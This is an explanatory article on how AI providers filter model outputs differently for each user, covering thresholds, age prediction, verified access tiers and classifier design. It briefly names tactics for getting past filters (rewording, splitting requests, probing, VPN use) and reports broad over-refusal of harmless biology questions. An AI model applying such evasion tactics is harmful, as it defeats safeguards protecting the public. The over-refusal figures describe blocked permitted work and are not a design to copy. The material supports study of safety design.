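# User-specific filtering of AI model outputs and how users get around it

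## What a user-specific output filter is

Companies that run generative AI models often use an output filter, a component that checks the model's text or images before or while the user sees them and can change or stop them. The simplest filters treat all users alike. A user-specific output filter also takes account of who is asking. For example, it might show a full paragraph about a poison to a hospital toxicologist but withhold it from a schoolchild.

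To filter outputs differently for each user, the system needs some information about the user. The user profile is the part of that information that affects filtering, which can include settings the user has chosen, an estimated age, credentials the company has verified, and flags from earlier requests. Some profiles are a single yes or no, such as whether the user has passed an identity check, while some research systems keep a separate number for each kind of content.

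### From draft to decision

After the model drafts an answer, a classifier, usually a smaller model with this one job, scores the draft for membership in each restricted category, such as virology or sexual content. A rule then uses the user's profile to find the threshold that applies to them in each category. If a score is above its threshold, the system refuses, cuts a passage, or hands the request to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. The system then logs the event, and the log can be added to the user's profile, where a run of flags may count against later requests.

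In symbols, let *s*(*c*, *y*) be the score of output *y* in category *c*, and let *t*(*c*, *u*) be the threshold for user *u* in that category. The rule is:

act on *y* for user *u* if *s*(*c*, *y*) > *t*(*c*, *u*) for some restricted category *c*

A filter that treats everyone alike is the special case in which *t* does not vary with *u*. For example, suppose a passage about viruses scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the threshold is 0.5 for an unknown user and 0.9 for a vetted laboratory, the laboratory sees the passage and the unknown user does not. The rule can produce false positives, where it flags acceptable content, and misses, where it lets restricted content through. For a given classifier, raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

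When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described a similar filter. Separate AI systems look for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When one of these systems flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests.

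Real products don't fit this scheme exactly. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a block can come before the model starts answering or partway through its answer. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. Strictly speaking, a check that blocks before there is any output is a filter on the request, but the same rule describes it with the request in place of *y*.

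The next version of the model is an example of *t*(*c*, *u*). *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that in September 2026 the company released one model as Fable 5.1 for everyone and as Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for people and organisations it has vetted. Life scientists in its programme get safeguards suited to professional research in their field, while all other safeguards stay in place. This raises a biologist's threshold for biology but not for hacking.

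### Why one threshold for everyone fails

The main argument for considering who the user is comes from dual-use content, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends, so the text alone is not enough to decide whether to show it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with the example "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A laboratory working on a vaccine needs the answer, but someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system could use it too.

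If the laboratory and the unknown user make the same request in the same words and the model drafts the same answer, the filter gives both drafts the same score. With one threshold for everyone, either both users get the answer or neither does. A low threshold refuses the laboratory, which Wybitul calls an over-refusal, while a high one lets the unknown user have the answer, an under-refusal. Even a classifier that recognised virology perfectly would score both drafts the same, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two users.

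Users often explain what they are working on elsewhere in the conversation, but Wybitul argues that this can't settle the difference, because users supply all of that context themselves and an adversary can make it up. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a live product, where sophisticated malicious actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. The disguise works because ordinary research can involve similar tasks. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic parts of snake venom.

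Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, in effect setting a very low blocking threshold for the whole public, and accepted that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it released a retrained classifier that lets through many more everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Better classification therefore restored access to much of the plainly benign material but left dual-use material about as restricted as before, as Wybitul's argument would predict. For dual-use material, Anthropic plans verified access, in which it loosens the filter after checking a person's or organisation's identity and purpose. OpenAI similarly acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can create high friction for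 some researchers doing beneficial work.

Misuse isn't the only reason to consider who the user is, because some outputs put the user at risk. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In et al., 2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group of users. For example, an AI shopping assistant can order beer for most customers without a problem, but the same order is harmful for a customer with alcohol use disorder. The paper's benchmark pairs 157 profiles, made up of medical conditions and criminal records, with 1,507 instructions that a model ought to refuse for that profile. The 18 models tested refused 18.6% of them on average, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. The models were given the profile each time, so the results show that a system can have the right facts about a user and still fail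 to use them. All of these models are now old, and the test measured their own refusals, mostly without a separate filter, so the figures don't show how well a current system would do.

### Wybitul's access-control framework

Wybitul's remedy is to also use facts that a user cannot establish just by typing them. He borrows access control from computer security, where it determines who may open which files. The system refuses requests in the grey zone by default, and users gain access to particular kinds of knowledge by proving something about themselves.

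The provider starts by sorting sensitive material into content categories, each with a subject and a risk rating. Existing schemes, such as the biosafety levels for laboratories, mostly rate whole organisms or compounds, which is too coarse. Specialists would have to divide the knowledge about each one into smaller pieces and judge how often people use each piece for harmless and for harmful work. Wybitul finds it somewhat encouraging that the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules already list precursors as well as the controlled compounds.

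Each category then gets a form of verification. In his sketch for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to all, but users must pass an identity check to get protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR and hold a biosafety certificate to get information on viral surface proteins. He argues that identity checks deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators after an incident, though they reveal little about a user's intentions.

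The system has to recognise which category an answer belongs to while the model is writing it. Wybitul considers it impractical to have a separate model for each level of access, since a provider might have to maintain dozens. He also sketches a design with expert modules inside a single model, which is related to the approach in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). The option closest to current practice is a classifier outside the model, like those companies already run. But a classifier fast enough to keep up with the model is often less capable than the model, and attackers can exploit that gap.

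The last part of the framework is a graded set of responses. If the classifier's score is high and the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would give access to the category. If the score is borderline, the system might let the model finish, but log more and review the answer before the user sees it. It could also tighten restrictions on users who repeatedly violate the rules. In the notation above, a credential raises *t*(*c*, *u*) above any score the classifier can give for one category, without changing it for the others.

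User-specific filtering would place little burden on ordinary users where the provider would otherwise have refused. The provider can ask for verification only in those cases, which gives legitimate users an option they did not have before. This is safe only if the checks are strict enough to keep most adversaries out. Closing the under-refusals, where the model answers requests it should refuse, would burden users more because it restricts knowledge that is now openly available.

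Wybitul estimates that a deliberately crude rule requiring verification for every query about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of queries. He got this figure from a keyword search over topic labels in the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of one million anonymised conversations from free and Pro users of Claude.ai. A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%. For comparison, he cites Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier Anthropic safeguard, which wrongly refused around 0.5% of queries.

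The estimate is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. It misses questions about viruses in conversations with other labels, while its keywords for cells and nerves capture much that has nothing to do with pathogens. It also excludes business customers. More importantly, an average over all users obscures how unevenly the check would affect them, since a virologist would face it on nearly every work question. Fable 5's launch was fairly close to a live trial of such a broad rule, with a fallback instead of the certificate check. Its safeguards, including those for hacking, were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Anthropic still narrowed the biology classifier within two months.

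Wybitul proposes the framework without testing it experimentally. He calls it high-level and says that nobody has validated any of the three ways of classifying outputs for this use. He also concedes that it ties real identities to requests, which risks surveillance and leaks, and that certificates available only in some countries would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere.

Cases reported in the press after he wrote raise a harder objection. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic blocked several scientists and state-backed research groups. One user, affiliated with a military research institute, had asked for help with a grant application for work meant to make a virus more transmissible. Someone like that might well hold a biosafety certificate. A credential is good evidence of a person's identity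 and employer but much weaker evidence of their intentions, which were half of the original question.

### Who sets the filter

The filters described so far are provider-set, meaning that the company or an administrator imposes them on the user. A second kind, the user-set filter, is one that people choose to control what they see themselves. *Promptimizer* (2025) contrasts the centralised filters that most internet users rely on with tools that let people build classifiers for their own feeds.

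Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, built a user-specific filter for hateful comments on social media. People rather than an AI model wrote the comments, but the filter uses the decision rule given above. Each reader's profile holds a threshold for each of ten dimensions of harm, so a reader who can't stand violent language but doesn't mind rough political argument gets a low threshold for violence and a higher one for disrespect. The system hides a comment when its score exceeds the reader's threshold.

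The test used 100 profiles drawn from people who had rated such comments for a dataset. On a measure that combines both kinds of error (macro F1, where 100% is perfect), one rule for everyone scored 61.8% and the personalised system scored 81.5%. A simpler version that used the same profiles but only one model call scored 74.5%, so most of the gain came from using the reader's profile. The filter missed 2 of the 752 comments that the reader considered hateful, but it hid 311 of the 950 that the reader found acceptable, about a third.

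An error rate like that is a nuisance in a user-set filter, but the user can loosen the setting. In a provider-set filter, the same rate would deny many people something they legitimately want and leave them no setting to change. This is why only provider-set filters give users a reason to get around them. Users have that reason even when the provider means to protect them, as with the customer with alcohol use disorder who still wants the beer.

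A single product can contain both kinds of control. Fable 5 users cannot switch off the classifier, but they can switch off the automatic change of model, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic then invites them to edit the message and try again. This is sensible advice for someone whose message was flagged by mistake, but someone with bad intentions would do the same, and it can be hard to tell the two apart from a single request.

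Four terms cover most of what users do when a provider-set filter blocks them. Rewinding means returning to an earlier point in a conversation and generating again, with or without an edit. Rewording means asking for the same thing in different words or with a different stated purpose. Splitting, which Wybitul and others call decomposition, means getting restricted content through several requests that each look acceptable. Probing means sending requests to learn what the filter flags.

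## How the system decides what kind of user it is serving

A filter with different thresholds for different users can apply the wrong one if the system misjudges who is asking. Companies have four main kinds of evidence about this: what the user says in the chat, the account settings, the user's behavior over time, and verified identity documents or professional records.

One way to compare them is to ask how much more often a piece of evidence turns up among people who should get looser filtering than among people who shouldn't. Call this ratio *L*:

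*L* = P(evidence | should get access) / P(evidence | should not get access)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a user should get access are the odds before the evidence multiplied by *L*, the probability of seeing that evidence from a legitimate user divided by the probability of seeing it from an impostor. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half the people who ask for help with penetration testing (attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weak points) are professionals and half are impostors. If both groups are equally likely to call themselves professionals, *L* is 1 and the claim doesn't change the odds. If an identity and employer check passes 80% of the professionals and 4% of the impostors, *L* is 20, and passing the check raises the odds from even to 20 to 1. Evidence is therefore most useful when impostors would struggle to produce it.

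### What users say and what their accounts record

Users can easily say who they are in the chat, but an impostor can type the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing bugs or an attacker looking for a way in. The word "my" implies that the code belongs to the user, which the model usually can't check. The system can also misjudge honest users, since most people don't explain their job before asking a question.

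Systems do act on users' statements when those statements go against the user's interest. According to *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for Anthropic's verified access scheme, Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from security professionals it has vetted. ChatGPT users who give an age between 13 and 17 go straight into the teenage version, but giving an adult birth date doesn't guarantee the adult version, since teenagers have more reason to lie about their age than adults do.

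Account settings last beyond one conversation, but many of them only store what the user said earlier. A birth date typed at sign-up is no more reliable than the same date typed in the chat. ChatGPT's age setting at least shows only an age category and doesn't let the user edit the date.

Settings are better evidence of what kind of user someone is when another person controls them, such as a parent or an employer's administrator, but the company then relies on that person to choose them carefully. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, for example, an administrator grants looser cybersecurity filtering to particular roles, while on the smaller Team plans the grant covers every user in the organisation. Anyone who borrows a colleague's login also gets that colleague's profile.

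Location is another weak signal. Leong reports that one of the researchers Anthropic blocked for risky biology work responded to a refusal by using VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, to reach less restricted models. Anthropic's countermeasures included blocking regional proxy networks.

Nationality was even harder to determine because the user profile did not include it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The company said it could not reliably apply this rule in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*.

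### Estimating age from behaviour

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating the ages of people on ChatGPT's consumer plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. Together these signals can override the birth date on the account.

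When the company isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer version. The reasoning behind such a default is easy to write down. Let *p* be the estimated probability that a user is under 18, *H* the harm of treating a minor as an adult, and *A* the cost of treating an adult as a minor. Restricting the account has the lower expected cost when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*A*, which rearranges to:

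*p* > *A* / (*A* + *H*)

If a company considers missing a minor nine times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, it should restrict every account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. Most accounts just above that cut-off would belong to adults. An easy appeal reduces the harm of wrongly restricting an adult, which justifies an even lower cut-off. OpenAI's launch post gives neither a cut-off nor an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many adults the system restricts or how many teenagers it mistakes for adults.

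Behavioural inference requires no extra steps from users, so it is easy to apply to millions of people. However, the company has to study how all of them use the product to find the minority who are under 18. Errors are unavoidable because habits overlap. A teacher preparing lessons might be mistaken for a pupil, and a teenager interested in tax law might be mistaken for an adult. When a family shares an account, the estimate is based on several people's habits. Faking the signals is harder than faking a birth date because a teenager would have to keep up adult habits without knowing how much each one counts. Opening a new account should not help much either if OpenAI applies its cautious default to accounts with little history.

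Adults the system has restricted can appeal through Persona, an outside company that verifies identities. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It checks the birth date on the document and compares the photo with the selfie. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. The option isn't available on every account, but adults can verify at any time if an updated prediction has moved them to the teenage version.

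Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Adults who dislike having their habits analysed can therefore avoid it by showing their face or passport to another company. But the check only establishes that an adult was present on one occasion. If a child later uses the account, OpenAI no longer considers the behavioural signals that might have revealed the change. Age prediction is presumably less accurate than a passport check, but it monitors the account over time.

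### What changes for a teenager

Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed accounts it believes belong to minors in ChatGPT for Teens. Its filters reduce graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model is also instructed not to use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings. Additions for schoolwork include a reminder that steers pupils who seem to be trying to skip an assignment towards step-by-step help.

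Parents who link their account to the teenager's can set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, manage features such as memory, and receive notices in a few high-risk situations, such as signs of acute distress. They can't read the conversations. Both the company and the parent therefore choose settings for the teenager, who has little say over either set.

The system removes the protections when it concludes that the user has turned 18. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes a notice to the user about a week beforehand and another to any linked parent, after which the link ends. The user can then turn on a filter that reduces sensitive content, but it doesn't restore all the earlier protections.

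Mistakes are awkward to correct. If the system wrongly classifies a 16-year-old as an adult, only the 16-year-old can start the age check that would restore the protections. Parents cannot verify on their child's behalf, so OpenAI advises them to talk to their child about it. Because a teenager may be happy to keep the adult version, while an adult given the teenage version has every reason to appeal, the company will learn much more from complaints about the adults it wrongly restricts than about the teenagers it lets through.

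### Verified access for security professionals

Age is a simple fact that an official document can prove. A user's profession is harder to check, and the purpose of a request is harder still. Companies have gone furthest in cybersecurity in trying to check both, because defenders and attackers alike need to find flaws in software and test whether they can be exploited.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By May, the classifier blocked vetted users of its GPT-5.5 model less often when they analysed malware, sorted vulnerabilities by urgency or checked that a patch worked. It still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group of users, responsible for critical infrastructure, got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable.

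OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with two requests. The first is for working code that demonstrates a published flaw, which the model refuses to give an ordinary user but provides to a vetted one. The second is to try that code on a live system. The vetted user's model refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber does it. OpenAI chose both examples, so they explain the policy but don't show how reliably the filter applies it.

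The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in. The key's secret must be impossible to move off the device, so a password manager or phone doesn't qualify. Requiring the key makes a verified account much harder to steal or to share remotely, but OpenAI learns nothing from it about the user's intentions.

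Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October 2026. The table shows both companies' tiers side by side as of the start of December.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What is looser | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and approved organisations | Fewer cyber refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards on the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra models |
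| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations with a separate approval | Fewer cyber refusals on Astra and Terra, plus access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs a further approval; abusive or unauthorised work |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations that do security work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing and building attack tools |
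| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | High-risk tests of critical infrastructure |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and flight software | Uses that Anthropic prohibits in every tier |

Those prohibited uses include extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI's usage policies also continue to apply, and both companies warn that approved users may still get refusals for legitimate work.

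Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government identity document and describes their security work, and the company aims to decide within two days. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without industry accreditation needs at least two testers with recognised certificates, a recent client document, and a business registration at least a year old. The age requirement means an impostor can't qualify by registering a company just before applying. Anthropic also asks for links to public registries and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For Specialized Access, it reviews each applicant together with the US government.

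Even here, some of the evidence is only the applicant's word. Organisations attest to their own security controls, and an in-house team confirms that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic can check that a testing team exists far more easily than it can check who owns each server the team attacks.

Verification can also fail because of technical faults. OpenAI found one in its process for Daybreak Blue, removed the affected users' access and apologised. Those users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule verification decisions or explain the checks behind them, so an honest applicant who fails may never learn why.

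A person's approval applies only in certain settings. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface have to use an approved project and mark each request for Daybreak, or the standard safeguards apply. Anthropic likewise ties access to particular workspaces or roles. The same engineer can have a loose filter in the security team's workspace and a strict one elsewhere, which limits the damage if someone gains unauthorized access to part of the account.

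### Two names for one model

Anthropic's paired models show what users gain by being vetted. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted users, again share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. When Anthropic announced the previous pair, it let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but still redirected requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and scans of compiled programs to its weaker Opus models.

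Both versions use the same model, so differences in their test scores mostly reflect the filter. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The gap was wider for the earlier pair on a coding benchmark, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they cover broad sets of tasks. Someone who does only penetration testing would notice a much larger difference.

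Access to Mythos has widened in stages, starting with a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give cyberdefenders its strongest model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another route, building the model into Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches for a person to review. Because the product is so narrow, customers get some of the model's benefit without being able to ask it whatever they like.

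The checks on Mythos users continue after approval. Anthropic's 30-day data retention also applies to them by default, although eligible cybersecurity customers who already have a no-retention agreement can keep that agreement.

### Checking people in biology

The case for giving more weight to the person and less to the content is strongest in biology. Verified access applies the banking practice of know-your-customer to AI models. Banks have long had to establish who their customers are and what they want an account for.

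Leong reports Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that people who misuse biology rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon. The danger comes from many pieces of specialised help, each of which could belong to a vaccine project.

Anthropic responded to that ambiguity at launch by blocking broadly, which affected ordinary people. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* quotes a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and reports that harmless requests stopped some sessions partway through a task. The retrained classifier fires 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Research questions remain difficult, and they are where knowing who the user is would help most.

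Another advantage of checking the person is that most of the burden would fall on specialists such as virologists, who can best carry it because they usually have an employer, a laboratory and a safety record that someone can look up.

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, and by late November 2026 researchers could apply through it for access to the biology abilities of Mythos 5.2. Under the terms OpenAI had published by June, its programme is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI weighs their biosafety controls, security and intended use before it lets its models give more detailed answers in dual-use areas, and it still blocks anything associated with weaponisation.

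That last restriction matters because a dangerous user may have good credentials, as the case of the military-affiliated researcher showed. In terms of the ratio above, an institutional check can have a high *L* against outsiders who pretend to be scientists, but *L* is close to 1 against a real scientist with bad aims, who passes as easily as any colleague. In the researcher's case, a content classifier flagged the request. Checking people is therefore well justified for the wide middle range of research questions, but poorly justified for the few answers that could do enormous harm, which the provider still has to restrict for everyone.

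Another objection is that access is unequal, and the programmes' rules support it. Mythos 5.1 launched for US organisations only, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI's biology programme excludes scientists whose institutions aren't already customers. Anthropic says that even its discounted Claude subscription for scientists, which doesn't loosen any filter, requires a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution to register. That rules out independent researchers and junior researchers without a supportive supervisor. Access is broader in cybersecurity, where Daybreak Blue and Defense Access both accept individuals. Amateur biologists have no close equivalent to the public record of discovered flaws that security researchers can point to.

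Companies could reduce the inequality by accepting more kinds of evidence, such as a reference from a recognised laboratory abroad. But each new kind can also be forged, and a company with few staff who know a country's institutions will struggle to tell a small university from a front organisation. Companies are tempted to refuse all users from that country instead, because it is cheaper.

Verification also raises a privacy problem, because it ties a biologist's name to questions that may include unpublished research. Having an outside company check identities, as OpenAI does with Persona for age, means the provider doesn't hold passport images, but the questions are still tied to the name. Anthropic is preparing a system that runs its safety monitoring on data stored in the customer's own cloud, with the customer doing any human review by default. This protects a company's secrets better,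 but if the customer is the one misusing the model, the suspect's employer is in charge of the review.

### Borrowed accounts and passed-on answers

False profiles work best when each one is cheap to create. Anthropic says that people who copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. An identity check makes that much more expensive because each account needs a plausible person behind it. The check is less effective against a real person who lends out an account, and a security key doesn't stop its owner from signing in and handing the laptop to someone else.

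Providers restrict the sharing of access mainly through seat limits and rules. Anthropic lets organisations with Red Team or Specialized Access add only members of the team named in the application, and counts every administrator towards the seat limit. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the looser filtering until it is back within it. This penalty gives the organisation a reason to police its own staff, and the limit is one of the few rules here that software can enforce without information about users' intentions.

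Passing on answers is harder to stop, because a cleared user can copy text to anyone. Anthropic's rules focus on verified firms that resell the model's help to unverified customers. By default, approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that serves clients needs a separate approval for each service, and its staff must review the finished work before the client gets it. The client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products that place the same limits on customers, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model directly.

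A firm that breaks these rules can lose its place in the programme, but the provider has to detect the violation first, and some violations are easier to detect than others. An account-level check could flag a verified account that suddenly starts asking about the systems of dozens of unrelated companies. But if a cleared scientist asks an ordinary question within their field and forwards the answer to a friend, the provider's records look the same as if the scientist had kept it.

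## How outputs are scored and thresholds set for each user

After a system has assessed the user, it needs to score each answer and compare the score with a threshold. A classifier produces the score, and most classifiers are built from a written policy.

### From a written policy to a score

A filtering policy lists in ordinary language what the filter should catch and what it should let through. Anthropic calls the policy behind its biology classifier a constitution. When Anthropic revised that classifier in August 2026, its staff rewrote the constitution to describe in detail the harmless uses it should allow, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. The staff then produced new training examples from the constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content.

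*PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates most of this process. The system first splits a policy into separate rules. For each rule, a language model writes instructions for producing test questions. Some instructions name the rule, and others approach it indirectly, for example by asking about traditional foods when the rule concerns allergens. Several models then write the questions, and another model fixes the roughly 2% that are unclear.

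Next, the system collects answers that follow the rule and others that break it. Models with safety training often refuse to write answers that break the rule, so the researchers use models without it. A panel of language models scores every answer from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance) against a written rubric, and the average becomes the label. Finally, the researchers train a small model to predict that label from the question and answer alone. Because this filter doesn't receive the policy as input, its scores for cases missing from the examples are guesses.

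The filter computes a separate score for each of 17 rules in one pass, and whoever deploys it chooses the thresholds. This would suit user-specific filtering well, because a profile would only have to record which rules apply to the user and how strictly. For example, the filter could show a roast chicken recipe to most people but hide it from someone who had asked for vegan answers. Storing a few numbers would be enough to add a user, but the filter has to be retrained on newly generated examples to cover a new rule.

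The alternative is a larger model that reads the policy every time it scores an answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, and OpenAI has published policies for teenagers that developers can give it as prompts. They cover subjects such as graphic violence, harmful body ideals and age-restricted goods. A developer can edit the policy and see the effect at once, but the model is slow. In tests by Fatehkia and colleagues, it took more than a second per answer, while their filter took about a hundredth of a second.

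The comparison of the two approaches covered four rules, with 400 to 1,300 question-and-answer pairs per rule that three people had rated. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both false positives and false negatives.

| Rule | Small filter trained on the rule | Best model that reads the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for under-13s | 63% | 69% |
| Respects a vegan diet | 88% | 82% |
| Fits regional cultural norms | 54% | 46% |
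| Limits medical advice | 78% | 82% |

Neither approach scores higher overall, so speed is the better argument for the small filter. Both did well on the vegan rule, which is easy to state. The under-13 scores are poor for a rule that a company might want to apply to millions of children, but the raters also disagreed a lot about those answers, and a classifier can't learn a clear line from people who don't agree on one. Disagreement explains less of the failure on cultural norms, where the filters did worst even though the raters agreed more than they did on the under-13 rule.

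Filters can also miss harmful requests that use specialised vocabulary. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to a risky asset, so someone asking how to hide large haircuts is asking for help with misleading accounts. A filter without financial knowledge may let the request through. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and had a language model write harmful questions about them. They also made harmless questions from encyclopedia articles in the same fields, so that the classifier would not treat jargon itself as a warning sign.

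Three language models from different developers then sorted each example into one of 13 kinds of harm or marked it harmless. The researchers kept an example only if at least two models agreed on its category. This rule removed 4.8% of the specialised material. They report that their classifier beat WildGuard, a general-purpose one, by up to 15.3% at judging answers in these fields.

The comparison by Fatehkia and colleagues supports this. The larger ExpGuard model scored 93% on the specialised test and WildGuard scored 76%, although their averages across seven tests were only two points apart. However, gpt-oss-safeguard also scored 93% on the specialised test, so a company that can afford a bigger classifier may not need to train one on each profession's vocabulary.

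### Whole answers and streamed text

Scoring an answer is simplest once the model has finished it. The classifier then has all the context, but the user has to wait. Chat products usually show text as the model writes it, so the classifier has to score the unfinished answer repeatedly and stop it if the score gets too high. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) describes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as supporting this kind of check. For its GPT-Live voice models, OpenAI similarly checks both sides of the conversation as it happens, so that the system can steer or interrupt the reply.

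An unfinished answer is harder to judge, since the opening lines of a harmless protocol and a dangerous one can be identical. Repeated checks also create more chances for a false positive. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags harmless text in 1 check out of 1,000, and it checks an answer 100 times. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful flag would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

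Real errors aren't independent, because each check covers mostly the same text as the one before, so the true error rate per answer would lie between 0.1% and 9.5%. The provider therefore has to measure errors per answer, because an error rate per check can make a streaming filter look far more accurate than it is for users.

Frequent checks also take a lot of compute. A newer version of Constitutional Classifiers reduces this by using two stages. The first classifier handles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to the second. If the second uses ten times as much compute as the first and receives 5% of conversations, the average compute per conversation is 1.5 times that of the first stage alone, rather than the ten times needed to run the second on every conversation.

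### Deriving the threshold from costs

A provider could pick a threshold by trial and error, but it can also derive one from what each kind of mistake costs, as in the age example in the previous section. For an answer, let *p* be the probability that showing it to this user would cause harm, *C*(miss) the cost of showing a harmful answer and *C*(block) the cost of withholding a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when:

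*p* > *C*(block) / (*C*(block) + *C*(miss))

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1%.

The formula helps explain why companies pair broad filters with a fallback. A user who gets an answer from a weaker model loses less than one who gets a refusal, so *C*(block) is smaller and the company can justify a lower threshold. The size of the reduction depends on the task. A pupil revising cell biology loses almost nothing by getting the weaker model's answer, but that answer may be useless to someone who needs the stronger model's abilities.

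### Where the user's profile enters

The probability *p* depends on both the text and the user. The starting probability, or prior, is the share of requests from people with this kind of profile that would lead to harm. The text then multiplies the odds of harm by a factor *F*, which is how many times more often such text appears in harmful cases than in harmless ones. Evidence about a user multiplied the odds in the same way in the previous section.

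Suppose the threshold is 1% and an answer about a virus has an *F* of 20. If 1 in 1,000 such requests from the general public is harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 20 gives a probability of about 2%, so the filter blocks the answer. In a vetted group where 1 in 100,000 such requests is harmful, the probability for the same answer is about 0.02%, so the filter shows it.

The rule can also be written as a limit on *F*. If *q* is the threshold probability and *b* is the prior for the user's group, the filter should block when:

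*F* > [*q* / (1 − *q*)] × [(1 − *b*) / *b*]

In the example, the limit is about 10 for the general public and about 1,010 for the vetted group. The vetted group's limit is about 100 times higher because its prior is 100 times lower. These limits serve as the user-specific threshold *t*(*c*, *u*) from the first section.

A user's profile can also make the filter stricter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. In the terms used here, the flag raises the prior, so some text that would be acceptable from an unknown user now crosses the threshold.

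A miss can be harmful enough to justify blocking even a user with a very good profile. If a miss in some category would do a million times as much harm as a wrongful block, the threshold falls to about 0.0001%, and the vetted group's 0.02% is 200 times that. This is a reason for verified access programmes to keep weaponisation off limits to everyone, however carefully they check applicants.

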